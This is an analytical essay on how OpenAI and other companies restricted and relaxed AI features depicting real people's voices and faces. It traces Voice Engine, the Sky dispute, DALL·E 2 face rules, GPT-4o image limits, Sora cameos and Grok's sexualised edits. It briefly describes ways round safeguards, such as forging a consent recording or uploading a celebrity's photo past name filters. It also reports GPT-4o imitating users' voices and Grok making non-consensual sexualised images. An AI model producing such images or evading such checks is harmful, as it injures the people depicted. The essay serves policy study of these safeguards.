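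In 2023 OpenAI asked whether its models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether blind people should receive special consideration. It was also considering letting celebrities opt out, as Google did. Gemini's behaviour shows how Google answered the question about public figures, but it does little for the blind testers who wanted help with family photographs. In 2025 none of the six models, including Gemini, named an ordinary man from his profile picture, and they would be no more likely to recognise a tester's relatives.

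## Whether a restriction can last: Voice Engine and GPT-4o's preset voices

OpenAI announced Voice Engine, its model for copying people's voices, on 29 March 2024. On 27 October 2026 an ordinary customer still couldn't use OpenAI's services to copy a voice from a recording. By then the restriction had lasted 942 days, more than three times as long as OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model.

Throughout that time, people could buy the same ability from other companies. Startups already sold voice cloning on the day of the announcement, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that ElevenLabs, a competitor, had recently raised $80 million and claimed more than 40% of the Fortune 500 as users. Outside equivalents therefore existed from the start, whereas GPT-2's took about six months to appear, and the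 limit could only control what people did with OpenAI's own tool.

### How Voice Engine copies a voice

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It trained the model on speech recordings paired with transcripts. The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make when reading a given text, and learned how those sounds vary with voice, accent and style.

To copy a particular person's voice with Voice Engine, the user supplies 15 seconds of that person's speech, a transcript of the sample and some new text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how that speaker would say the new text. OpenAI doesn't retrain the model for each speaker, so anyone who can change the sample can change the voice.

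A preset voice comes from the same process. OpenAI hires an actor, records a 15-second sample and stores it. Customers pick a voice from a menu and send only text, so they can't supply a recording of someone else. A thief could still use a preset voice to read a fraudulent script, but it wouldn't sound like someone the victim knows. OpenAI could therefore sell speech from Voice Engine but withhold voice copying by giving customers no way to upload a sample.

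OpenAI released preset voices made with Voice Engine twice in 2023. In September it added five to ChatGPT, and in November it released six through its API, so that developers could, for example, add spoken versions of blog posts to a website. OpenAI had been showing policymakers what the model could do since that summer, but it didn't tell the public about Voice Engine until six months after ChatGPT users began hearing the voices.

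### A launch reduced to a preview

OpenAI originally planned to offer voice copying through its API to as many as 100 developers on 7 March 2024, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which cites TechCrunch. The company had trademarked the product and set its prices. It wanted developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or who showed "innovative and responsible" uses of the technology. Instead it postponed the launch and, on 29 March, published a preview with no way to sign up. About ten developers had access, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Cautiously Releases Powerful Voice Cloning Tool*, an unofficial summary of TechCrunch's report.

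Some of those partners needed more than preset voices can do. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, translated people's speech into other languages while keeping their own voices. Doctors at the American health system Lifespan used audio from a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Other partners mainly wanted more variety. Livox, for instance, offered people who can't speak a choice of less robotic voices that stay the same across languages.

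OpenAI required its partners to get the original speaker's explicit and informed consent and to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. Partners couldn't build tools that let individual users create voices of their own. OpenAI also monitored how partners used the model and watermarked the audio so that it could trace a recording back to Voice Engine.

OpenAI said any broad release of such technology should have two safeguards. The service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and it should keep a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI set no date and didn't promise to release the model once both were in place. These conditions were still more specific than anything it had announced in advance for GPT-4's image input.

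OpenAI said it was being cautious because of the risk of misuse, which it said was on people's minds "in an election year". BGR suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to avoid controversy before the vote. That could explain the first seven months, but OpenAI kept the limit after the American election in November 2024. In March 2025 it released new speech models with preset voices only, and said in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) that it was "exploring ways" to let developers bring their own. In May it told TechCrunch that it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited set of partners. In August it again chose preset voices for its Realtime API, which developers use to build spoken conversations, and said in *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) that it did so to prevent impersonation.

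### The first custom voices for sale

OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers listed custom voices "for eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, 626 days after the preview. A week later, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) referred to "broader access" to the feature, so some customers may have had it earlier. Access was therefore first widened at most 626 days after the preview.

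In 2024 OpenAI had written about using the feature to teach children and restore lost speech, but Salama was now offering it to companies that wanted a "unique brand voice" for customer support. He reported that the new models produced more natural speech and copied the original sample more faithfully. He wrote that OpenAI limited the feature to eligible customers for safety, but he didn't explain who was eligible or report any new tests of misuse.

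OpenAI probably began offering custom voices because companies that were already building telephone agents wanted them. Pressure from competitors does little to explain the timing, since they had been selling voice copying all along. OpenAI had made the Realtime API generally available in August, after thousands of developers had tried it, and some of them would naturally want an agent with its own voice. Such companies are also fairly easy to vet, since each has to go through an account director or the sales team. By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising custom voices as a selling point for its new speech model in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

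### Copied and described voices in October 2026

By late October 2026, OpenAI's customers could create a new voice by having one copied from a recording or by describing one in words for the system to invent. OpenAI set out different rules for each method in its developer guide.

| | Copied from a recording | Made from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Eligible customers, through the sales team | All API customers |
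| What the customer supplies | A consent recording and a sample of the same voice | A written description of an adult voice |
| Most voices per organisation | 20 | 100 |
| Where the voice works | GPT-Live and three older speech services | GPT-Live only |

Before a voice can be copied, the speaker has to read a set sentence aloud in one of 16 languages. In the English version, the speaker claims to own the voice and consents to OpenAI using it to make a synthetic one. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The customer then adds a sample of up to 60 seconds, and OpenAI rejects it if the two recordings come from different people.

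This check should stop somebody who has only a voicemail or an online video of the victim, because the victim is unlikely to have said that exact sentence. It is weaker against someone who has another company's voice-copying tool. The sentence is public and the customer uploads the recording as a file, so a forger could try to generate the sentence in a copy of the victim's voice. OpenAI may screen consent recordings for synthetic speech, though it doesn't describe such a test in the guide. But a forger who can pass the check this way already has a convincing copy of the voice, so they have little need for OpenAI's tool.

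The consent recording broadly meets OpenAI's 2024 condition that a service should verify the speaker. OpenAI doesn't mention a no-go list in the guide, so customers can't tell whether it has one. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's proposal, which was for a broad release, because the company still sells copied voices only to selected customers.

Voices generated from a written description carry less risk than copied ones. A customer might ask for a warm, unhurried adult voice with a mid-range pitch, and OpenAI needs no consent because it copies nobody's recording. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the feature's release to all API customers on 16 October 2026. The rules forbid children's voices and requests to imitate a named person or fictional character. Words like "raspy" and "low" are unlikely to reproduce a private person's voice well enough to fool their family. Somebody could get closer to a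 celebrity's voice by trying many descriptions and keeping the best result. OpenAI warns that it can't guarantee a voice will be unique.

OpenAI also lets developers create voices from descriptions for their customers, within the limit of 100. In 2024, it barred Voice Engine's partners from letting individual users create voices. It has therefore released to the general public the part of the feature that serves companies wanting a distinctive voice, and withheld the part a fraudster would want most. This probably makes the remaining restriction easier to keep, because fewer customers now have a reason to complain about it.

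### GPT-4o's speech and the Sky dispute

Unlike Voice Engine, GPT-4o generates the words it speaks. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May 2024 and planned to let paying ChatGPT users try the new Voice Mode "in the coming weeks". In June the company confirmed that it would limit the model's speech to preset voices, in keeping with its caution over Voice Engine.

By then one of the existing presets, Sky, had caused a dispute. It had been among ChatGPT's five voices since September 2023. A week after the GPT-4o announcement, Grantham-Philips (2024) reported that OpenAI was halting use of the voice because the actor Scarlett Johansson found it "eerily similar" to her own. Johansson had played an AI system in the film *Her*.

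OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's side. Its casting team advertised for actors on 10 May 2023, received more than 400 submissions within a week and drew up an initial list of 14. OpenAI chose five and recorded them in June and July. On 11 September Sam Altman talked to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice, and she declined a week later. He asked her to reconsider on 10 May 2024, three days before the GPT-4o announcement.

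Altman said that Sky was another actress's voice, that OpenAI had cast her before it approached Johansson, and that the company never meant the voice to resemble Johansson's. If OpenAI's dates are right, it didn't hire this actress as a substitute after Johansson turned it down. But the dates can't show whether anyone liked the actress partly because she sounded like Johansson. Altman approached Johansson twice, so he did want her voice in the product.

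Consent rules alone can't settle a dispute like this, because Sky's actress had agreed to the use of her natural speaking voice but Johansson had not consented to anything. Seven weeks before pausing Sky, OpenAI had proposed a no-go list that would block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Such a list might have blocked Sky even if the resemblance was accidental, and its actress would have lost work because of her natural voice. A ban on deliberate imitation would be fairer to her, but someone would have to prove what the developer intended. OpenAI said it opposed deliberate imitation and denied having done it, but paused the voice out of respect for Johansson.

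The new speech feature also took longer to release than OpenAI had suggested. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages in total, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI announced the model about six weeks before they finished. The first three rounds of testing used an internal tool, and only the last, with 65 testers, used the iPhone app as a customer would. By 8 August, 87 days after the announcement, OpenAI was running a limited trial of the new voice mode. It opened a public beta for developers in October, about five months after the announcement. GPT-4o's image output took even longer.

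The testing dates suggest that safety work caused at least part of the delay. The Sky dispute probably wasn't the main cause, since OpenAI could drop one voice and still offer the other four.

### Why GPT-4o sometimes imitated its users

Restricting Voice Engine to preset voices is simple because the customer never supplies any audio, but GPT-4o receives a sample of the user's voice whenever someone talks to it.

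OpenAI puts an actor's sample of the preset voice in the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation, and trained GPT-4o to answer in that voice. The model generates each new stretch of sound from everything that came before it, including the actor's sample and the user's speech. During testing, it occasionally answered in the wrong voice. In one recording, it exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's.

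OpenAI linked some of these incidents to very short and often inaudible messages, which users sent when they coughed or talked over loud background noise, such as in a car. Spoken conversations also involve more turns than typed ones, and users and the model interrupt each other more often. Most likely, the model sometimes misidentified whose turn it was and continued the user's side of the conversation. Training it to refuse requests for imitation wouldn't fix this, because the users hadn't made any.

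OpenAI therefore built a classifier that compares the voice in GPT-4o's output with the chosen preset as the model produces the audio. If the voices don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. OpenAI tested the classifier on clips of other preset voices, clips in which the model had imitated a voice from the prompt, and recordings of real people.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
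|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of wrong voices that the classifier caught, so a perfect score means it caught all of them. How much that proves depends on the number of clips, which OpenAI didn't publish. If the classifier caught all of 300 wrong voices, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. OpenAI also counted only "meaningful" deviations from the preset, without defining "meaningful".

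Precision is the share of the classifier's alarms that were correct. About one alarm in 25 was false in English, and one in 20 in other languages. False alarms would probably make up a much larger share in ordinary use, where wrong voices are rare. If half of OpenAI's test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean about four false alarms for every 100 normal conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the classifier would stop that one and about 42 normal ones. OpenAI admitted that it was disconnecting more conversations than necessary in languages other than English, and called this a usability problem it was working on.

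OpenAI had found the weakness partly through outside testers, whose multilingual recordings showed that the classifier worked less well in some languages. It also used Voice Engine, which it had withheld, to help test the safeguards on its successor, GPT-4o. OpenAI needed spoken versions of its existing written tests, so it had Voice Engine read them to GPT-4o in a range of voices, including 27 English ones from speakers in many countries.

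The problem seems to have shrunk since then. In 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice models with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that when testers tried the model without the surrounding safeguards, it already complied with OpenAI's rules on voice cloning and impersonation. The card gives no figures for this finding, so it can't be compared with the GPT-4o results. If the finding is right, OpenAI now relies less on a classifier to keep its models to the chosen voice.

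### What one company's limit achieves

Criminals continued to commit voice fraud while OpenAI withheld Voice Engine. BGR cited reports that ranked AI voice cloning as the third fastest-growing scam of 2024, and described phone calls in which criminals imitated victims' relatives. The ranking is second-hand and doesn't identify the tools the criminals used. It also measures growth, which can be fast for a crime that is still rare. This evidence shows that OpenAI's restraint didn't stop the fraud, but not whether releasing Voice Engine in March 2024 would have increased it.

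BGR worried that Voice Engine would make fraud cheaper. According to Sumability, OpenAI planned to charge $15 per million characters, and SiliconANGLE noted that ElevenLabs reportedly charged considerably more. A minute of speech takes roughly 900 characters, so it would have cost about 1.4 cents. Even ten times that price wouldn't deter a thief who hopes to steal thousands of dollars. A campaigner sending the same fake message to a million people would need to generate it only once. The price would matter mainly to someone who wanted a different one-minute message for each person, which would cost $13,500 at OpenAI's planned price and $135,000 at ten times that.

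OpenAI's limit probably has more effect on casual misuse. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. Most of them have no reason to open an account with a specialist voice-copying service. BGR gave the example of an ordinary person who copies a friend's voice for fun and makes it say something humiliating. That person might try a button in an app they already use but wouldn't look for another product. Jack Clark drew a similar lesson from the misuse of machine-written text.

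If so, keeping voice copying out of ChatGPT does more good than keeping it from developers. An API customer has to write software before it can copy anyone's voice, and OpenAI can check the customer's identity and cancel its account.

The restriction's effect on organised fraud depends on the least careful seller, because a criminal needs only one. If every rival demanded a consent recording as strict as OpenAI's, OpenAI could open its own service with the same check and make little difference to fraud, since criminals would find it no easier to use than the others. If one popular rival asked customers only to tick a box, criminals would use that rival whether or not OpenAI opened its service. In both cases, continuing to limit who can use OpenAI's service adds little protection beyond its consent check, except against people who can fool the check and can't get a voice copied anywhere else.

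Watermarks have the same weakness. OpenAI can trace audio from its own models, and in July 2026 it announced watermarks for some of GPT-Live's speech. But an investigator who finds no OpenAI watermark in a suspicious call learns only that the voice probably came from somewhere else.

OpenAI has its own reasons to keep the limit, even if the public gains little from it. Preset and described voices meet most customers' needs, so it loses few sales. A famous victim of voice cloning could cause it a great deal of trouble, as the company learned from Sky, even though the actress who recorded that voice had fully agreed. These incentives help explain why the restriction outlasted the election, more than two years of competition and OpenAI's own plan to sell the feature.

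The restriction most hurts people who need one particular voice. In October 2026, a speech therapist who wanted to copy a patient's voice had to ask OpenAI's sales team or use another company. The consent check could be an even greater obstacle for a patient like the one at Lifespan, whose doctors recreated her voice from an old school video. She had already lost her fluent speech and might not have been able to read the required sentence aloud, in which case OpenAI would have had to make an exception for her.

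## Better safeguards or competition: why limits on real faces were lifted

An image generator can raise the same problem as a voice-copying tool, because the customer may upload a photograph of someone who never agreed to it. OpenAI has kept voice copying from most of its customers, but it began letting them edit pictures of real faces in 2022 and make pictures of celebrities and politicians in 2025. It credited better safeguards for both changes, though competitors already offered similar tools with fewer rules each time.

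### Three limits in DALL·E 2

OpenAI had separate rules for DALL·E 2, its second image generator, on sharing realistic faces that the system had made up, editing uploaded photographs of real people, and depicting public figures. It changed these rules at different times, sometimes loosening them and sometimes tightening them. Reports from 2022 often describe them as a single ban on faces.

In February 2022 OpenAI asked about 25 outside researchers to look for flaws in the system. According to the Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022), the researchers recommended that OpenAI remove the ability to generate or upload realistic faces, because people might use it for harassment and bullying. OpenAI declined, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, said removing the feature would have prevented the company from working out how to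 offer it safely.

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April (Fortune, 2022) and gave access to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It asked them not to share realistic faces. In May, Jang (2022) explained in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI was still working on the system's biases. For example, one group of testers had found that the prompt "ceo" produced only white men.

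On 21 June, 76 days after the announcement, OpenAI told testers they could share realistic faces of people who didn't exist. In an email quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, it credited two new measures against deceptive images. DALL·E 2 would now block images of any public figure, not only politicians, and reject uploaded photographs of faces. Some early testers had been able to edit such photographs until OpenAI removed the feature, as The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* notes.

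| What a user wanted to do | Before 21 June 2022 | From 21 June | From 19 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a realistic face of an invented person | OpenAI asked testers not to | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit an uploaded photograph of a face | Possible in the early test version | Blocked | Allowed with the person's consent |
| Depict a public figure | Politicians blocked | All public figures blocked | All public figures blocked |

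OpenAI's reason for lifting the limit on sharing didn't match the reason it gave in May for imposing it. The June measures dealt with deception, not bias. OpenAI introduced a technique for making pictures of people more varied by 20 July, after it had allowed sharing. In its internal evaluation, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If bias had been the main obstacle, we would expect OpenAI to have introduced this technique before the June email.

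On 19 September, OpenAI again allowed people to upload and edit photographs of faces, 166 days after the announcement but only 90 days after the June email. Access to DALL·E 2 was still by invitation, so ordinary customers couldn't use the feature until OpenAI removed the waiting list on 28 September, 175 days after the announcement.

### Stronger filters or Stable Diffusion

OpenAI told users in a letter that it made the September change because it had improved its safeguards and people wanted the feature back. Gizmodo (2022) quotes the company's examples, including users who missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL·E to show patients possible results. Filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, and that it had worked to reduce false alarms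 and built new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

The competition had also changed over the summer. The image generator Midjourney had opened to the public in July with looser rules. On 22 August, 28 days before OpenAI's letter, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, whose weights had already leaked. Willison (2022), in *22nd August 2022*, described it as similar to DALL·E but completely open source. The software included a safety classifier, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users they could readily adjust the classifier's settings, and the licence made them responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Emad Mostaque, who led the project, called restrictions like OpenAI's "paternalistic".

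The Verge's *OpenAI's image generator DALL-E can now edit human faces* reported that rivals such as Stable Diffusion had "outflanked" OpenAI. Competition is a plausible reason for lifting the limits on real faces, but a company could also loosen a rule after a rival's launch by coincidence. Error rates, criteria set in advance and the timing of the change could help show whether it was due to better safeguards or competition.

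Error rates would be the best evidence. A filter typically gives each request a score and blocks those above some threshold. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then more forbidden requests get through. The filter has improved only if it blocks more forbidden requests without more false alarms, or has fewer false alarms without missing more forbidden requests. To check OpenAI's explanation, an outsider would need the rates of false alarms and missed requests on the same test images, before and after the change. OpenAI didn't publish them in September.

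The closest figures are from May, when OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) calculated about 450 violations among the three million images people had made. This total is probably too high, because OpenAI's percentage covered only images that users downloaded or shared. The figures also leave out any violations the system missed, so they are weak evidence that misuse was rare.

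Still, about 70% of the flags in May turned out not to be violations. If OpenAI had published the same figure in September, outsiders could have seen whether false alarms had fallen. They would also have needed a count of missed violations from a separate check of unflagged images.

Written criteria would also be useful evidence, especially if OpenAI had set them before Stable Diffusion came out, but OpenAI published none. If a July memo had allowed face uploads to return once the filters caught 99% of sexual images, and a September test had met that target, this would strongly support OpenAI's account that better safeguards were the reason. A late-August memo with a proposal to match Stable Diffusion would support the competition explanation.

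The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI may have been improving its filters since June and finished in September by chance. But it also had some warning about Stable Diffusion. By 18 August, just over a thousand researchers had the model and a public release was weeks away, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). OpenAI was also about to open DALL·E 2 to everyone, which gave it a commercial reason to restore a popular feature even without a new competitor.

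Competition may have affected when OpenAI allowed face uploads, but it didn't make the company drop every limit that its rivals lacked. Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that stopped DALL·E 2 from depicting public figures, an obvious difference between the two products. If OpenAI had simply wanted to match its rival, it would probably have dropped this limit too, but the company kept it for another two and a half years. When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts to remove the names of public figures, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

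But the new safeguards had an obvious weakness. Days after the September change, a Washington Post reporter uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, which OpenAI's rules on public figures should have prevented. The filters may have worked when users typed a celebrity's name but not when they uploaded the celebrity's picture. If so, allowing uploads let users get around a limit that OpenAI still meant to enforce.

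The rule about consent was even harder to enforce. OpenAI had no way to tell whether a user who uploaded a photograph of a woman was that woman, her husband or a stranger. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) found it unclear how OpenAI would enforce the rule, and The Verge thought it essentially impossible to enforce in advance. A filter can recognise pornography from the picture alone, but it can't easily recognise a harmless-looking picture that puts someone at a party they never attended.

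OpenAI probably improved its filters, and users clearly wanted the feature. Abran Maldonado, an artist who worked as a community liaison for OpenAI, thought the company was finally listening to people who had resented its rules. But OpenAI published nothing to show that its filters had become good enough between June and September. Competition from Stable Diffusion probably made OpenAI less willing to wait until it could show that they had.

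### GPT-4o's pictures of public figures

OpenAI showed GPT-4o producing images on 13 May 2024 but didn't offer the feature to customers until 25 March 2025, 316 days later. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison remarked on the delay and noted that Google's Gemini had "beat them to it".

ChatGPT sent written prompts to DALL·E 3, a separate model. GPT-4o generates images itself, so it can draw on the whole conversation and any photographs the user uploads. It can also follow more detailed instructions and make pictures that look like photographs. These abilities made the feature more useful but also made it easier to alter a picture of a real person in a damaging way.

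OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a chat model that can refuse requests and classifiers that check both requests and finished pictures. A model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules can also block a picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI didn't explain how much of the ten-month wait went into building these safeguards. In 2024 it said it also needed to work on infrastructure and usability. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) said that pictures often took up to a minute to make, so a shortage of computing power may have contributed to the delay, as it apparently did with GPT-4's image input. Google's earlier release could have given OpenAI a reason to hurry at the end, but it can't explain the months of delay before it.

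The new feature also had a different rule for public figures. DALL·E's safeguards were meant to block all pictures of them. GPT-4o could depict adult public figures, subject to the same restrictions on sexual, violent and hateful content that applied to edited photographs of anyone else. Those adults could opt out, and OpenAI still tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors. The full ban had lasted 1,008 days, from the June 2022 email to this launch.

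OpenAI justified the change by saying that pictures of real people are valuable for education, history, satire and political speech. These uses were just as valuable in 2022, so they could explain why OpenAI lifted the limit but not why it waited until 2025.

Joanne Jang, who had written the May 2022 update on DALL·E 2 and by 2025 led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave a fuller explanation that year in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real harm. She argued that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create. She also thought that developers undervalue the small pleasures and unexpected uses that a ban prevents, because they find it easier to imagine the worst case.

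Jang expected some people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards, and said this didn't do justice to the team's research and debate. She attributed the more permissive policy partly to a change of principle and partly to "more precise technical levers", meaning tools that can block a harmful picture of a person without blocking every picture of that person.

OpenAI relaxed several other rules in the same launch, which is good evidence for the change of principle. It allowed swastikas in educational or neutral settings and more violence in fiction. The model would no longer refuse to make somebody in a picture look heavier, a refusal Jang thought had wrongly implied that being heavy was offensive. OpenAI linked these changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A company that only wanted to match a competitor on public figures would have had less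 reason to revise these unrelated rules.

OpenAI didn't relax every rule. GPT-4o refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. OpenAI called this a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the tool.

Competition remains a possible influence. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that the looser limits at Musk's AI company xAI may have put pressure on OpenAI. xAI's chatbot Grok had been making pictures of politicians since August 2024. But Stable Diffusion, another less restricted tool, had been available for two years by then without leading OpenAI to lift its limits. Grok may have mattered more because a popular chatbot competes more directly with ChatGPT than a model people have to install themselves, though it is hard to say how much it mattered without internal documents.

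### The opt-out list

An opt-out requires people to act if they don't want to be depicted. An actor with an agent and a lawyer can probably find the form and fill it in, but a local councillor may not know that ChatGPT can draw her until somebody circulates a fake photograph. BGR criticised OpenAI for making deepfakes so easy, and one reader asked Jang what the policy meant for people who weren't public figures.

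Jang argued that an opt-out list spared OpenAI from deciding who was "important enough" to protect. A ban on depicting public figures does raise this problem, since the company has to list them and will leave some out. But OpenAI could also have avoided it by requiring permission from anyone its model could recognisably depict. That would have ruled out most of the satire and political speech it wanted to allow, because few politicians would agree to be mocked. The choice between opt-in and opt-out therefore depends on whether one worries more about losing satire or about failing to protect people who don't know they need to object.

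An opt-out also does little for private people. GPT-4o couldn't draw most of them from a name, but a user could upload a photograph of them. The main protections were then OpenAI's restrictions on what users could do to the photograph and its rule about consent. OpenAI acknowledged that some bullying would be apparent only to the victim. A picture of a schoolboy with a particular cartoon animal might pass any filter and still be cruel because the animal refers to his nickname.

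### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI published error rates alongside GPT-4o's image feature, which it hadn't done when it allowed face uploads in 2022. It tested the filters alone and then together with the chat model's refusals, using thousands of conversations from outside testers, thousands more that it generated automatically, and a set of prompts meant to resemble ordinary use.

| Source of the test prompts | Forbidden images produced: filters alone | With refusals added | Permitted requests refused: filters alone | With refusals added |
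|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automatically generated | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, OpenAI's added refusals prevented about 16 forbidden images per 1,000 but blocked about 85 additional permitted requests per 1,000. On realistic prompts, the refusals made little difference either way. The system produced more forbidden images on the realistic prompts than on the other sets, even though the realistic prompts weren't written as attacks.

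The tests can't show why OpenAI changed its rule on public figures. OpenAI didn't report a separate rate for pictures of public figures, and it didn't run DALL·E 3 on the same prompts, although it did compare the two models for bias. Because the rule had changed, a picture that would have counted as a failure under the old policy could also count as a success under the new one, so scores could improve even if the filters caught nothing more.

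OpenAI was more cautious about children. At launch it didn't let users edit realistic photographs of them, and it promised to consider whether it could safely allow this later. It built a classifier to tell whether an uploaded picture showed a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither, and tested it on nearly 4,000 images. The classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 pictures of children, so it missed about 33. It labelled only 77.6% of the 919 pictures of adults correctly. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, so many young-looking adults probably couldn't edit their own photographs.

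In this case, OpenAI published the error rates and the resulting inconvenience along with the limit. If it later allows edits of children's photographs, outsiders will be able to check whether a better classifier came first. They still won't have a target to measure that classifier against, because OpenAI didn't say how accurate it would have to be.

OpenAI's more recent tests are better suited to comparing safeguards. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the model's *System Card* (2026) warned that its greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people. OpenAI tested the model with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The model made 685 such pictures, and the filters caught 658 of them, leaving 27 that a user would have seen. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before drawing, it made far fewer forbidden pictures, but the filters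 caught 87.5% of them rather than 96.1%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) compares the old and new systems on the same prompts. Users would have seen a forbidden picture in 1.64% of cases with Images 2.0 and in 1.09% with the main version of Images 2.5. A comparison like this would have been useful in 2022. OpenAI noted that none of the differences in this measure were statistically significant, so the safeguards may not have improved at all. The 1.64% is also nearly twice the 0.87% implied by the April test of Images 2.0, which suggests that the September prompts were harder or the grading was stricter.

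Neither card has a separate rate for public figures. The September card puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category with religious satire, jailbreaks and other requests. The rate for that category fell from 2.08% to 1.64%, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from pictures of real people.

### Real people in Sora's videos

OpenAI was slower to allow real people in video. It showed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, outside testers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December, after earlier tests on a version without safeguards. At launch OpenAI let only a small group of users upload pictures or videos of people, and said it would let more users do so as it improved its protections against deepfakes.

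OpenAI restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing realistic people when it released Sora 2 by invitation on 30 September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* named the use of people's likenesses without their consent as one of the main new risks. People who wanted to appear in videos could use a feature called cameos. They recorded a short video of themselves, with sound, which the app used to check their identity and copy their appearance and voice. They could then choose who could put them in videos, withdraw that permission and remove videos that included them.

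Cameos solved much of the problem with uploaded photographs. DALL·E 2's users only had to promise that they had the consent of the person in the picture, whereas a Sora user had to appear in front of the camera, which a stranger with photographs of them couldn't easily do. The person could also see what others made with their cameo and withdraw their consent later. This let OpenAI offer the feature to many people without relying only on its filters to recognise every harmful use.

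However, dead people can't record a cameo, and OpenAI at first let users depict historical figures without anyone's permission. Users made videos of Robin Williams, and his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending them to her. Others made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, just over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request. It also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it not to use those figures' likenesses.

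Living performers complained too, including Bryan Cranston, whose voice and likeness appeared in Sora 2 videos without his consent. He took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret for these unintentional generations and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Its policy had required performers to opt in from the start, so the problem in Cranston's case was enforcement, whereas the policy itself had allowed the King videos.

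OpenAI had set a looser rule for the dead than for the living, and it tightened the rule when families objected. Neither better filters nor competition explains these changes. The families' complaints worked partly because they were well known. A less famous family could have made the same request, but would have been less likely to learn about a video or get journalists to write about it.

OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026. By late 2026 its rules on real people mattered mainly in ChatGPT's image generator, where users could still edit photographs and OpenAI relied on filters to block deepfakes. Sora's cameos had required people to verify their identity, but OpenAI didn't require this of everyone in an uploaded picture. Doing so would have ruled out most family photographs, and editing those was one of the uses OpenAI cited when it allowed face uploads in 2022.

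### Grok and Seedance 2.0

Two other companies launched tools with few limits on depicting real people and restricted them soon after. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people, mostly women, had posted. They asked it to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok often posted the results publicly in reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

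On 9 January 2026, X began letting only paying subscribers use Grok's image tools in replies on the network. This made users easier to identify but still let them buy access to the feature. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes make sexualised pictures of people, even when told that those people hadn't consented.

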